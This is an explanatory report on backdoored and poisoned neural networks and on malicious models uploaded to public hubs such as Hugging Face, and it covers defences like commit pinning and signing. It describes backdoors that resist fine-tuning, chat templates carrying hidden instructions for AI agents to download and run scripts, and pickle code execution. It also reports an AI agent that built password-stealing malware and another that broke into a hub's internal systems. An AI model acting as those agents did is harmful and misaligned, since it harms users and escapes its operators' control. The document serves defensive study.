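Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make any network immune to ordinary further training. The attacker runs three identical copies of the network in parallel and outputs the majority result. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority result stays the same. Every gradient is therefore exactly zero, and training on any data leaves the network unchanged.

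A user would notice this, because the model could not learn anything new. A more practical attack would protect only the part of the network that checks signatures. That part has no effect on the answer when an input lacks a valid signature, so with a suitable design its weights receive no gradient while the rest of the model learns normally. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't prove it for every design. Neither argument covers pruning or resetting layers to random values, because these methods change weights without following gradients.

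The bicycle team would also replace the output layer, where the signature check overrides the model's classification. An attacker would have to make the check alter the encoder's output instead, a case the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model has most reason to fear a white-box backdoor that does.

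### From special networks to downloaded models

An ordinary pretrained model doesn't meet the conditions of the 2022 white-box proof, because training has changed all its layers. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to some deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. They proved that the tampered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as untampered ones, so there is very little for any test to find. Their proof still requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers to neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting its owner change an input substantially while the model's output barely changes.

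Bogdanov and colleagues describe other attempts to extend the proofs. One covers some language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs that do the same thing was scrambled. This technique is far too inefficient to use in practice, and even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled programs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pretrained image classifiers, but under different assumptions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also covers modern classifiers, and its evidence comes from tests against several existing defences.

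*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted through the labels of poisoned data can't have the protection of a secret key. An attacker can't use this method to install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from labelled examples. If the attacker's training can teach a model to recognise triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

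Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a user who suspects nothing doesn't have. It also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

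The attacks in earlier sections are therefore very different from those in the proofs. Researchers planted most of the earlier backdoors by ordinary training, and scanners found many of them. Even if no test can catch every possible backdoor, a test could still catch every backdoor now in circulation. But the proofs do rule out a general guarantee. Sending a model test inputs cannot prove that it is free of backdoors, and a guarantee based on reading the weights would have to exclude the networks that the white-box proofs cover.

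### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Even without cryptography, poisoned data can be hard to identify because a poisoned example may also be a legitimate one. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on the result tended to classify pictures containing hats as cats, yet a picture of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", is a legitimate training example. Natural shortcuts like those in the TrojAI tests can also serve as triggers. For example, adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

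The bicycle team could run into this if one courier's name happened to appear only in genuine messages. The filter would learn to treat the name as a sign that a message is genuine, and a fraudster could exploit that. The team couldn't tell from the messages alone whether somebody had arranged the pattern.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate the assumption. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small patch, but an attacker can use a hat as the trigger instead. Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples have correct labels.

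Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature when *k* of its training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or how much one more example helps. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender should worry about it first.

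In eight tests on small pictures, removing the examples this method flagged raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger to at least 83%, from as little as 10.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two to three points. In one test the assumption failed at first because the data held so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, and the researchers had to measure strength on smaller samples of the data. They trained 100,000 models for each test, which is more than most users can manage.

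### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Their starting point is a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 58, the user picks a random number, such as 30, and uses the program to compute 37 + 30 and 58 − 30, then to add the results, 67 and 28, which gives 95. The program never receives 37 + 58 as an input, so an error there does not affect the result. Each round uses three calls and gives a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, so the majority answer over many rounds with new random numbers is very likely to be right.

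The researchers proved that a similar method works on a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender queries the model at random points on lines through the suspicious input, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median of many attempts. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, where an accurate model is usually right. The defender doesn't need the weights and assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which is easy to measure.

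The conditions on the task are much harder to meet. In the basic version, if the input has 1,000 numbers, the model's usual error must be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Other versions cover polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the difference between scams and genuine messages follows such a simple rule, so the bicycle team can't rely on this method.

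The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, a repair that requires less of the task. It works only if the attacker's changes are smaller than the defender's. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt the answers for all the inputs near the target.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender with the weights can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

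1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

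A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the *VC dimension* of the available functions. This measure of their flexibility is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The defender fits new functions to small random samples labelled by the suspect function, then takes a vote among their outputs on the input being checked. Few of the samples contain an altered answer, so the vote usually matches the original function. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

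Large networks are so flexible that this guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. If *d* were 400 million, for instance, a trigger word that occurs in one message in 10,000 would be far too common for the guarantee to cover.

When computing power is limited, defence is still possible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but not for general programs of moderate size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Decision trees are easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to an input before giving an answer, since an unusually long path suggests a special exception.

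The game gives the defender an important advantage by choosing the trigger at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that without a random trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no defender could tell which was which.

### Checking how a model was trained

A publisher could also let an outsider verify how it made the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "Proof-of-Training-Data", in which the publisher hands over the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random seed calculated largely from the data itself, so the publisher can't choose them freely. In principle this would block the white-box backdoor from 2022, which depends on doctored random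 numbers.

The main check relies on language models doing unusually well on text they have just trained on. The verifier tests each saved copy on 1% of the text from the training stage just before it, and looks for copies that don't do unusually well. The new checks take about 1.3% of the computing power used in the original training. The verifier also repeats some training stages in full. In the main experiment, which trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights in 18 stages, each repeated stage would add about 5.6%.

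These checks exposed records that joined two training runs and records with invented intermediate weights. Repeating a stage also revealed that the trainer had secretly added 5% extra text from another source. But Choi and colleagues offer no proof that the method is secure, and say that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors, small additions of data or small changes to the weights. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred documents were enough to create a backdoor, and that would be such a small addition.

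Even a perfect check would confirm only that the publisher used the declared data, and someone would still have to look for poison in that data. The bicycle team would need these records from both the company that trained the original model and the stranger who made the compact version.

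## What scans of public model hubs have found

Researchers built nearly all the attacks described so far to study them. To learn what attackers do in practice, security firms and academics examine files uploaded to public hubs. Nearly all the malicious uploads they report target the computer that loads the model, or the person using it, and don't depend on altered weights.

### The parts of a download that can carry instructions

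Altering a model's weights changes its answers, but those answers can't open a file or send a password over the internet unless a person or another program acts on them. Other parts of a download can contain code that the computer runs.

Some models have an unusual design, so their publishers include *loading code*, a program that sets up the network. If the user allows this program to run, it can usually do anything the user can do on the computer. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, call this a critical security concern for the hubs that permit it. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw that let a malicious model run code even when the user had refused to let loading code run.

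Files in some formats can also run code when opened. Pickle, an older format for saving Python objects, rebuilds an object by following instructions stored in the file, and an attacker can add their own. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 common formats by this risk. Pickle and four similar formats can run any code when a user opens the file. Four formats used by the TensorFlow and Keras software can do so in some circumstances. The other six, including Safetensors and GGUF, had no known way to run code. In mid-2024, more than 55% of the models they examined on Hugging Face used pickle or a similar format.

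A chatbot also comes with a *chat template*, which is text with some simple logic that the software running the model wraps around each prompt, for example to mark where the user's message begins and ends. Users rarely see the full text that reaches the model, so an attacker can add an instruction to the template unnoticed. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the template, so a user who keeps the original template also keeps the attacker's instruction.

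### A scan of 3.27 million repositories

The largest of these scans looked for malicious chat templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. A repository is the folder that holds one model's files. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories used GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers.

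The scan, part of a project called Malspark, found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one in every 655,000 repositories. All five were GGUF models, so the rate among GGUF repositories was about one in 45,000. Together, the five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, contained a hidden Windows program in a part of the file that the software running the model ignores. The attacker uploaded them with harmless templates, then changed the templates a few days later so that the models began every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and take control of the computer.

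The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Like the backdoors in earlier sections, these attacks had a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but both were in the template, which anyone can read, so they are much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights.

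The evidence does not support the "2400+ victims" in the report's title. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that loading the files does no harm unless the user also runs the suggested command or gives an agent permission to run commands. Some people had downloaded the first two models before their templates became malicious. The number of people harmed is therefore unknown and may be much smaller than 2,428.

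Düzgün's scanner analysed 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden after the weights, without running any model. It can produce a clean copy of a file by removing the hidden data and the malicious template, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain in the copy. The rate of one in 655,000 therefore applies only to these two ways of hiding an attack, and isn't an estimate of how many models are malicious in general.

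The attacker changed the first two templates on the day of the scan, so a template check one day earlier would have found nothing wrong with them, even though the hidden program was already there. A single-day scan also misses anything the hub has already removed.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick also found an exact copy of one of the malicious files on another hub, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a file from a hub also leaves any downloaded copies on users' computers.

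### Counterfeit models that run code

Other attackers published malicious files disguised as models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a popular language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user allowed the loading code to run, it secretly mined cryptocurrency on the server. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

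The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads. One of them, which contained no neural network, accounted for 28,412. Pluto saw only nine machines start mining, probably all in one cluster, and they stopped after about six minutes. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main account had received about $5,000. Nine machines are unlikely to have earned that much in six minutes, so the attacker had probably infected others that Pluto did not see. It is unclear whether there were dozens of victims or thousands.

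Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts that published the campaign's first repositories after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

In November 2026, the security firm JFrog reported another case, in which an AI agent published the malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The first model claimed to be a fine-tuned Llama, but its files were designed to steal passwords and access keys from any computer that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent tested it on its own machine, and the test sent the agent's keys to a public page on Hugging Face. The leaked data showed that the agent ran on GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

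Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, which had no weights and triggered no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the attacker had received any victim's data, so there are no known victims.

JFrog, Pluto and most of the other firms that report such incidents sell security products, so they benefit from worry about malicious models and from showing that other scanners miss things. In Pluto's case, the scanners that failed to flag the fake models came from JFrog and another security firm, Protect AI. The basic findings are still credible, because Hugging Face removed the repositories and other people could examine the files. Claims about the scale of the harm deserve more doubt, especially when they rest on download counts. Düzgün, whose scanner is open-source, also has an interest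 in its success.

### Academic measurements

In an academic study with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face, Zhao and colleagues measured how often malicious code appears in uploads. They examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets over three months in 2024. Their tool extracted suspicious code without running it and traced what the code would do with the data it collected, such as sending a password to another computer. They then reviewed the results by hand.

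The scan found 91 malicious models, as well as nine malicious datasets among the 6,578 that came with loading scripts. One of the nine had a script that stole passwords saved in the user's browser. For the bicycle team, this means a public dataset can be dangerous even if every message in it is correct. Hugging Face planned to stop running such scripts without the user's permission.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead ran every model. Their system, ModelShield, loads a model in isolation, gives it an artificial input, and records its requests to the operating system. It then filters out the actions of the surrounding software and compares the rest with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. They ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs over about six weeks in spring 2026. All 41 malicious models they found were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face.

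| Scan | What it looked for | Hugging Face models examined | Models flagged as malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful code in model files | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | Harmful actions when the model runs | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Düzgün, 2026 | Malicious templates and hidden data | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

These rates don't show a trend, because the scans checked for different things. Ali and Case also examined only recent uploads, which the hub had less time to remove. The denominators include many repositories without a usable model, and in the 2024 study, 19% were empty.

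Many of the flagged models were tests by researchers and did no real damage. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 flagged models as real-world malware, or one in 52,500 of the Hugging Face models they ran. In an earlier investigation, JFrog flagged about 100 models and considered only ten of them "truly malicious" (HITB, 2024, republishing an Ars Technica article).

It isn't always clear whether a model was uploaded for research or for an attack. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from one account that were labeled as research and carried a warning not to download them. When loaded, the models still connected to outside servers and gave whoever controlled those servers access to the computer, so a user who missed the warning would have been as exposed as in a criminal attack.

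### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face checks uploads with antivirus software and a tool that lists the outside functions a pickle file calls. Other scanners work similarly, comparing a file's contents with a list of functions that attackers often use, such as those that run commands.

Checking model files against a list of suspicious functions catches simple attacks, but an attacker can often get the same result with a function that isn't on the list, or pack the file so that the scanner can't open it. A longer list creates false alarms because ordinary models use many of the same functions. In the first stage of the 2024 study, one common function accounted for 4,231 of 4,639 hits, and none of its uses turned out to be malicious.

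Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on their 41 malicious models. The weakest detected 29% of them and the strongest 93%. A fifth tool, which also runs the models, could analyse only 12% because it supports few file types. The comparison favours ModelShield, since a malicious model that all the tools missed would not be among the 41. ModelShield also detected all 29 evasion methods that other researchers had published, which is better evidence that it can detect attacks the other tools miss.

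One of the two real malware samples, another fake Qwen2 model, shows how delayed detection can help an attacker. The model gave the attacker control of the user's computer. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Each of the hub's scanners had either found nothing wrong or not yet examined it.

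Running each model takes longer than reading its files. The median test took 12.3 seconds, so one machine would need more than a year to test every model on Hugging Face. This method also detects only harmful actions that happen during the test. The models that Düzgün found do nothing harmful until a user or an agent runs the suggested command, so ModelShield would probably pass them. It would probably also pass a model with a backdoor in its weights, since producing a wrong answer involves the same operating-system activity as producing a right one.

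### Models under false names

Attackers often imitate a well-known publisher to get people to download their files. In May 2026, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reported a copy of an OpenAI release with a similar name and an almost identical description. The copy included a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The repository reached the hub's trending list and showed more than 200,000 downloads, about 80 times as many as the five Malspark models combined. The number of malicious repositories is therefore a poor measure of how many people they reach.

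Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts that posed as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and other companies. Hugging Face shows a badge next to verified organisations, but a visitor can easily overlook a missing one. A program that downloads a model automatically gets no indication of whether the organisation that published it is verified.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that attackers can take over the name of a trusted organisation's account after the organisation deletes or renames it. Software may still request the organisation's models under the old name. If an attacker registers that name and recreates a model's address, the software downloads the attacker's model instead. The researchers informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the problem remains for anyone who selects a model by name alone.

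This demonstration of a weakness doesn't show how often criminals have used it. The risk is greatest for systems that download a fresh copy each time they start. If the bicycle team saves its encoder and never downloads it again, a later change of ownership won't affect the saved copy.

In another demonstration, in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. On a benchmark for toxic language, the two models' scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

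PoisonGPT showed that someone could publish altered weights on a public hub and that an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the change. It did not test whether anyone would choose the model over the original, or whether the false answer would survive fine-tuning. Mithril was developing a service to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

A breach that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 shows that a hub's own systems are a possible route to users who download only from trusted accounts. Hugging Face said an AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems, as reported in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models. OpenAI later disclosed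 that the agents were its own, so this was not a case of criminals replacing models.

### Why criminals may prefer code

The attacks found on public hubs differ greatly from laboratory attacks, in which researchers mostly try to keep a poisoned model accurate and make its backdoor survive fine-tuning. Several real attackers uploaded malicious code without a model. The code ran as soon as a user loaded the files, before any training or accuracy test.

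Attackers probably favor malicious code over poisoned weights mainly because it is easier to make money from, not because poisoning is difficult. Gloaguen and colleagues poisoned a small model in a few hours. But a fraudster who poisoned an encoder would have to wait for a team to fine-tune and deploy it, find out which website was using it, and hope the trigger still worked. Code that steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency works on almost any suitable computer, whatever the model is for.

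Altering weights makes more sense for an attacker who can't get the same result by running code, such as one who wants a chatbot to favour a product in every company that uses it, or one whose target loads models only in an isolated environment. Criminals may also find altered weights more attractive as hubs and users move to file formats that can't run code. The incidents described here don't yet show this shift, although the malicious chat templates are one way around safer formats.

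### Whether anyone has planted a criminal backdoor in weights

None of these scans and incident reports confirms that a criminal planted a backdoor in a model's weights. PoisonGPT had altered weights, but it was a public demonstration. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because none of the scans tested the weights for backdoors.

Suppose *n* models on a hub have backdoors in their weights, and a scan has an independent chance *d* of detecting each one. The chance that it finds none is

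(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If one in 1,000 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million models had such a backdoor, *n* would be about 3,270. A scanner that caught just one in 1,000 of them would have about a 4% chance of finding none, so an empty result would be strong evidence against that many backdoors. But if the scanner can't detect backdoors in weights at all, *d* is zero and it will find none, however many there are.

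Victims might discover a backdoor without a scanner, but they would have less evidence than victims of malicious code. Pluto could follow payments to the attacker's account, and JFrog could read the data the agent had leaked. But the bicycle team would have to suspect the model and work out which part of a scam message got it past the filter.

The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against large, obvious attacks than against small, hidden ones. If a popular chatbot started advertising the same brand to thousands of people, somebody would probably notice and compare it with the original. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, in a model with a few hundred downloads, could go unnoticed for years. Searching a whole hub for such backdoors would require the weight scanners described earlier, whose false alarm rates are still too uncertain for that.

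## Surveys of practitioners, and checks on where files come from

Researchers have asked users whether they fine-tune the models they download and what they check first, information that scans of hubs don't provide. They have also compared the answers with the code that people publish.

### How common the practice is

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited respondents through social media, online communities and direct messages between 21 April and 6 July 2023, and did not pay them. Of the respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties and 24.3% said they use no third-party models. The other 27.6% gave a different answer or none.

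Many respondents also depended on public data. About 30% used none for training and 21% skipped the question, so roughly half used some or didn't know how much they used. Among respondents who said that no third party could access their training data, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources. An attacker who can alter those sources can tamper with the data without access to the company's copy.

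The researchers then compared these answers with what published attacks assume. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources; most took either less or much more. To plant a backdoor directly and then use it, an attacker needs access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, but only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders both. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they could in practice.

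This criticism is weaker for the attacks that concern the bicycle team. The researchers point out that an attacker who poisons a pretrained model doesn't need access to the victim's data. The share of altered data may also be the wrong measure, because a few hundred altered examples were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, regardless of the dataset's size.

The criticism applies more strongly to data theft. To extract customers' messages, Zhang and colleagues sent the chatbot about 100,000 requests in their attack's practical setting. Only about 17% of the survey's respondents allowed outsiders that many requests or set no limit, while 36.5% allowed none.

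### How people choose a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who had published models on Hugging Face. Three said they reuse models because they lack the computing power to train their own. The interviewees typically searched the hub, downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them and kept the one that performed best. Most treated popularity as a sign that other people trusted a model. Ten complained of missing information and nine of models that performed worse than advertised, but only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

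*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026), a newer survey, asked more directly about checks. It was conducted in April and May 2026 with 95 developers who use Hugging Face models in their software and 50 people who publish models there. The table shows the percentage of respondents who use each method to verify the model they build on. Respondents could give several answers.

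| Check | Developers who use models | People who publish models |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and description on the hub | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Academic papers | 34.7 | 56.0 |
| Reputation of the organisation | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Auditing the model by hand or inspecting its weights | 14.7 | 24.0 |

Another 11.6% of the developers did no verification. The most common check is the easiest to fool because it relies on the model's description, which the uploader writes. When asked for their three main worries about reusing models, 42.1% chose performance that doesn't match the claims, and 18.9% chose security weaknesses in the weights or code.

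Only 8.3% of the developers called "likes" and similar signs of popularity critical to their choice, which seems to contradict the interviews. Habits may have changed since 2022, or people may rely on popularity more than they admit. Popularity is a poor guide either way, since the fake OpenAI release described earlier reached the hub's trending list.

Reassuring labels can also make people less careful. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models, without telling them that the study was about security. When a script for Keras, a machine-learning library, had "safe mode" switched off, 83% worried that the model could run harmful code, compared with 15% when it was on. Yet the researchers had found ways to run code despite safe mode. About 74% of respondents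 felt more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans its files. When the researchers uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face with its permission, the hub labelled two of them "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their file format.

### Who answered, and what published code contains

If the 271 respondents were a random sample, the margin of sampling error on the 48.1% figure would be about six percentage points either way, but they weren't. Grosse and colleagues reached people, mostly in Europe and North America, who were active in professional communities and willing to answer 43 questions without pay. Some came from a machine-learning security community, so the group may be more careful than average. Students and hobbyists, who often have a single graphics card, are largely missing. The figure is good evidence that fine-tuning third-party models is common in industry, but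 it is more than three years old and doesn't give the exact share of practitioners who do it.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About 5% of the developers whom Ajibode and colleagues invited took part, so the 40% of respondents who check a model's tags and description are about 2% of those invited. Nobody knows what the developers who didn't respond do. Respondents may also describe what they think they should do instead of what they actually do.

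Published code suggests that technical checks are rarer than the surveys imply. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that only 47 of them (12%) specified which version of a model to load. If a publisher changed the model files, the other applications could receive a different model from the one their developers had tested.

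Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, and found references to them in more than 5,000 public code repositories. They searched 1,156 program files for recurring ways of loading these models. None of these patterns included a hash comparison or any other check on where the model came from. A flag often means only that a file format can carry code, so a project that loaded a flagged model was not necessarily loading malware. The search would miss checks that only a few projects make or that a person makes in a web browser.

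Users who leave installation to an AI coding assistant can still end up with unverified software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models on installing research software, and none of the setups ran a command to verify the software. The tests used ordinary software packages, but an assistant that skips the check for those may well skip it for model files too.

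### Confirming the publisher and fixing the version

The user can confirm the publisher by following the link to the hub from the organisation's own website, instead of searching the hub by name. This stops attacks that rely on a lookalike name, such as PoisonGPT. It doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the real account, or if the publisher has unknowingly built on a poisoned model. Hugging Face's badge for verified organisations is useful when present, but its absence means little, since Jiang and colleagues found it on only 199 of 6,243 organisations in 2022.

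The next step is to choose a specific version of the model. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository that records every change as a *commit*, with a long identifier calculated from the contents. If the user gives only the model's name, the software downloads the newest version. If they also give a full commit identifier, they get the same files every time. A version label such as "v1.0" is less reliable because the publisher can move it to other files.

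Pinning a commit would have protected anyone who had checked the Malspark models' chat templates before the attacker made them malicious. It should also stop someone who takes over an abandoned account name from swapping in other files, because the attacker can't feasibly produce different files with the same commit identifier. It doesn't protect against a backdoor that was there from the start, and users have to watch for security fixes in later versions.

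### Comparing a hash and verifying a signature

Users can check a model file with a cryptographic hash, as they can an image dataset. If the hash matches the publisher's, the file wasn't damaged or replaced on its way to the user, provided the publisher's hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An intruder who can replace a file on a hub may also be able to replace the hash shown next to it. A match also doesn't show that the publisher's own file was clean.

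A digital signature ties the hashes to a publisher. The best-known tool for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced its first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* on 4 April 2025. It works with any model format and size, and takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
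2. The publisher signs the list, either with a private key or by logging in through an identity provider, a service that confirms who they are.
3. The user downloads the files and the signature, and enters the identity they expect. With the login method, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, they also name the identity provider.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, and accepts the release only if they match the list and the signature belongs to that identity.

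The user has to know in advance whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign their own release under their own name and that signature will be valid.

If somebody broke into a hub and changed a signed model, verification would fail, because the intruder wouldn't have the publisher's key. But a valid signature shows who signed a model, not that the model is clean. The publisher may be the attacker, or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that signatures of this kind cover the stored files and not the origin of the training data.

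Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases in which the publisher signed the weights but not the templates and settings. Signing the whole release stops that attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

People who run chatbots on their own computers usually download a compressed copy of the model, often made by someone other than the original publisher, so many of them run a file that the publisher never signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm that it gives exactly the same file.

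A few missing details can be enough to prevent someone from reproducing a compressed file. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that described their process in some detail, but could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the descriptions alone. After they worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly each part was compressed, seven of eight files matched exactly. Users who download the signed original and compress it themselves do not have to trust whoever made the copy, but any backdoor in the original may survive.

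### Formats that hold only numbers, and a record of the data

Safetensors is a file format that stores a model's weights as arrays of numbers, with a short header giving their names and sizes. Reading the file doesn't run any code from it, so the format stops attacks that hide code in a pickle file. It can't stop a backdoor in the weights, because poisoned weights are also stored as numbers. It also doesn't make the rest of the download safe, since chat templates and the code that loads the model are in separate files.

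Publishers who switch to safetensors sometimes leave the old files in place. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) warns that users may then load an old, unsafe file by accident. Users can prevent this by setting their software to accept only safetensors.

A dataset needs the same care as a model. The user should write down the repository, commit and date, save a copy and calculate its hash. If someone later finds poisoned data in one version, the user can tell which of their models were trained on it. Comparing hashes shows whether the file was later replaced, but doesn't detect rows that were malicious from the start. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, Hugging Face's software for loading datasets doesn't compare checksums by default, so users have to switch on the full check.

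### How many publishers sign or use safe formats

In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Signing is more common in ordinary software, but still rare. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000 commits that people had pushed to selected GitHub projects.

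Even a signed commit on Hugging Face was hard to check independently. The hub didn't publish its users' public keys, so *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the hub's own mark that a signature was valid. That mark is little help to users if an attacker may have broken into the hub.

These figures predate OpenSSF's tool, and there is no comparable count of models signed with it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue. Models from little-known accounts are still likely to be unsigned.

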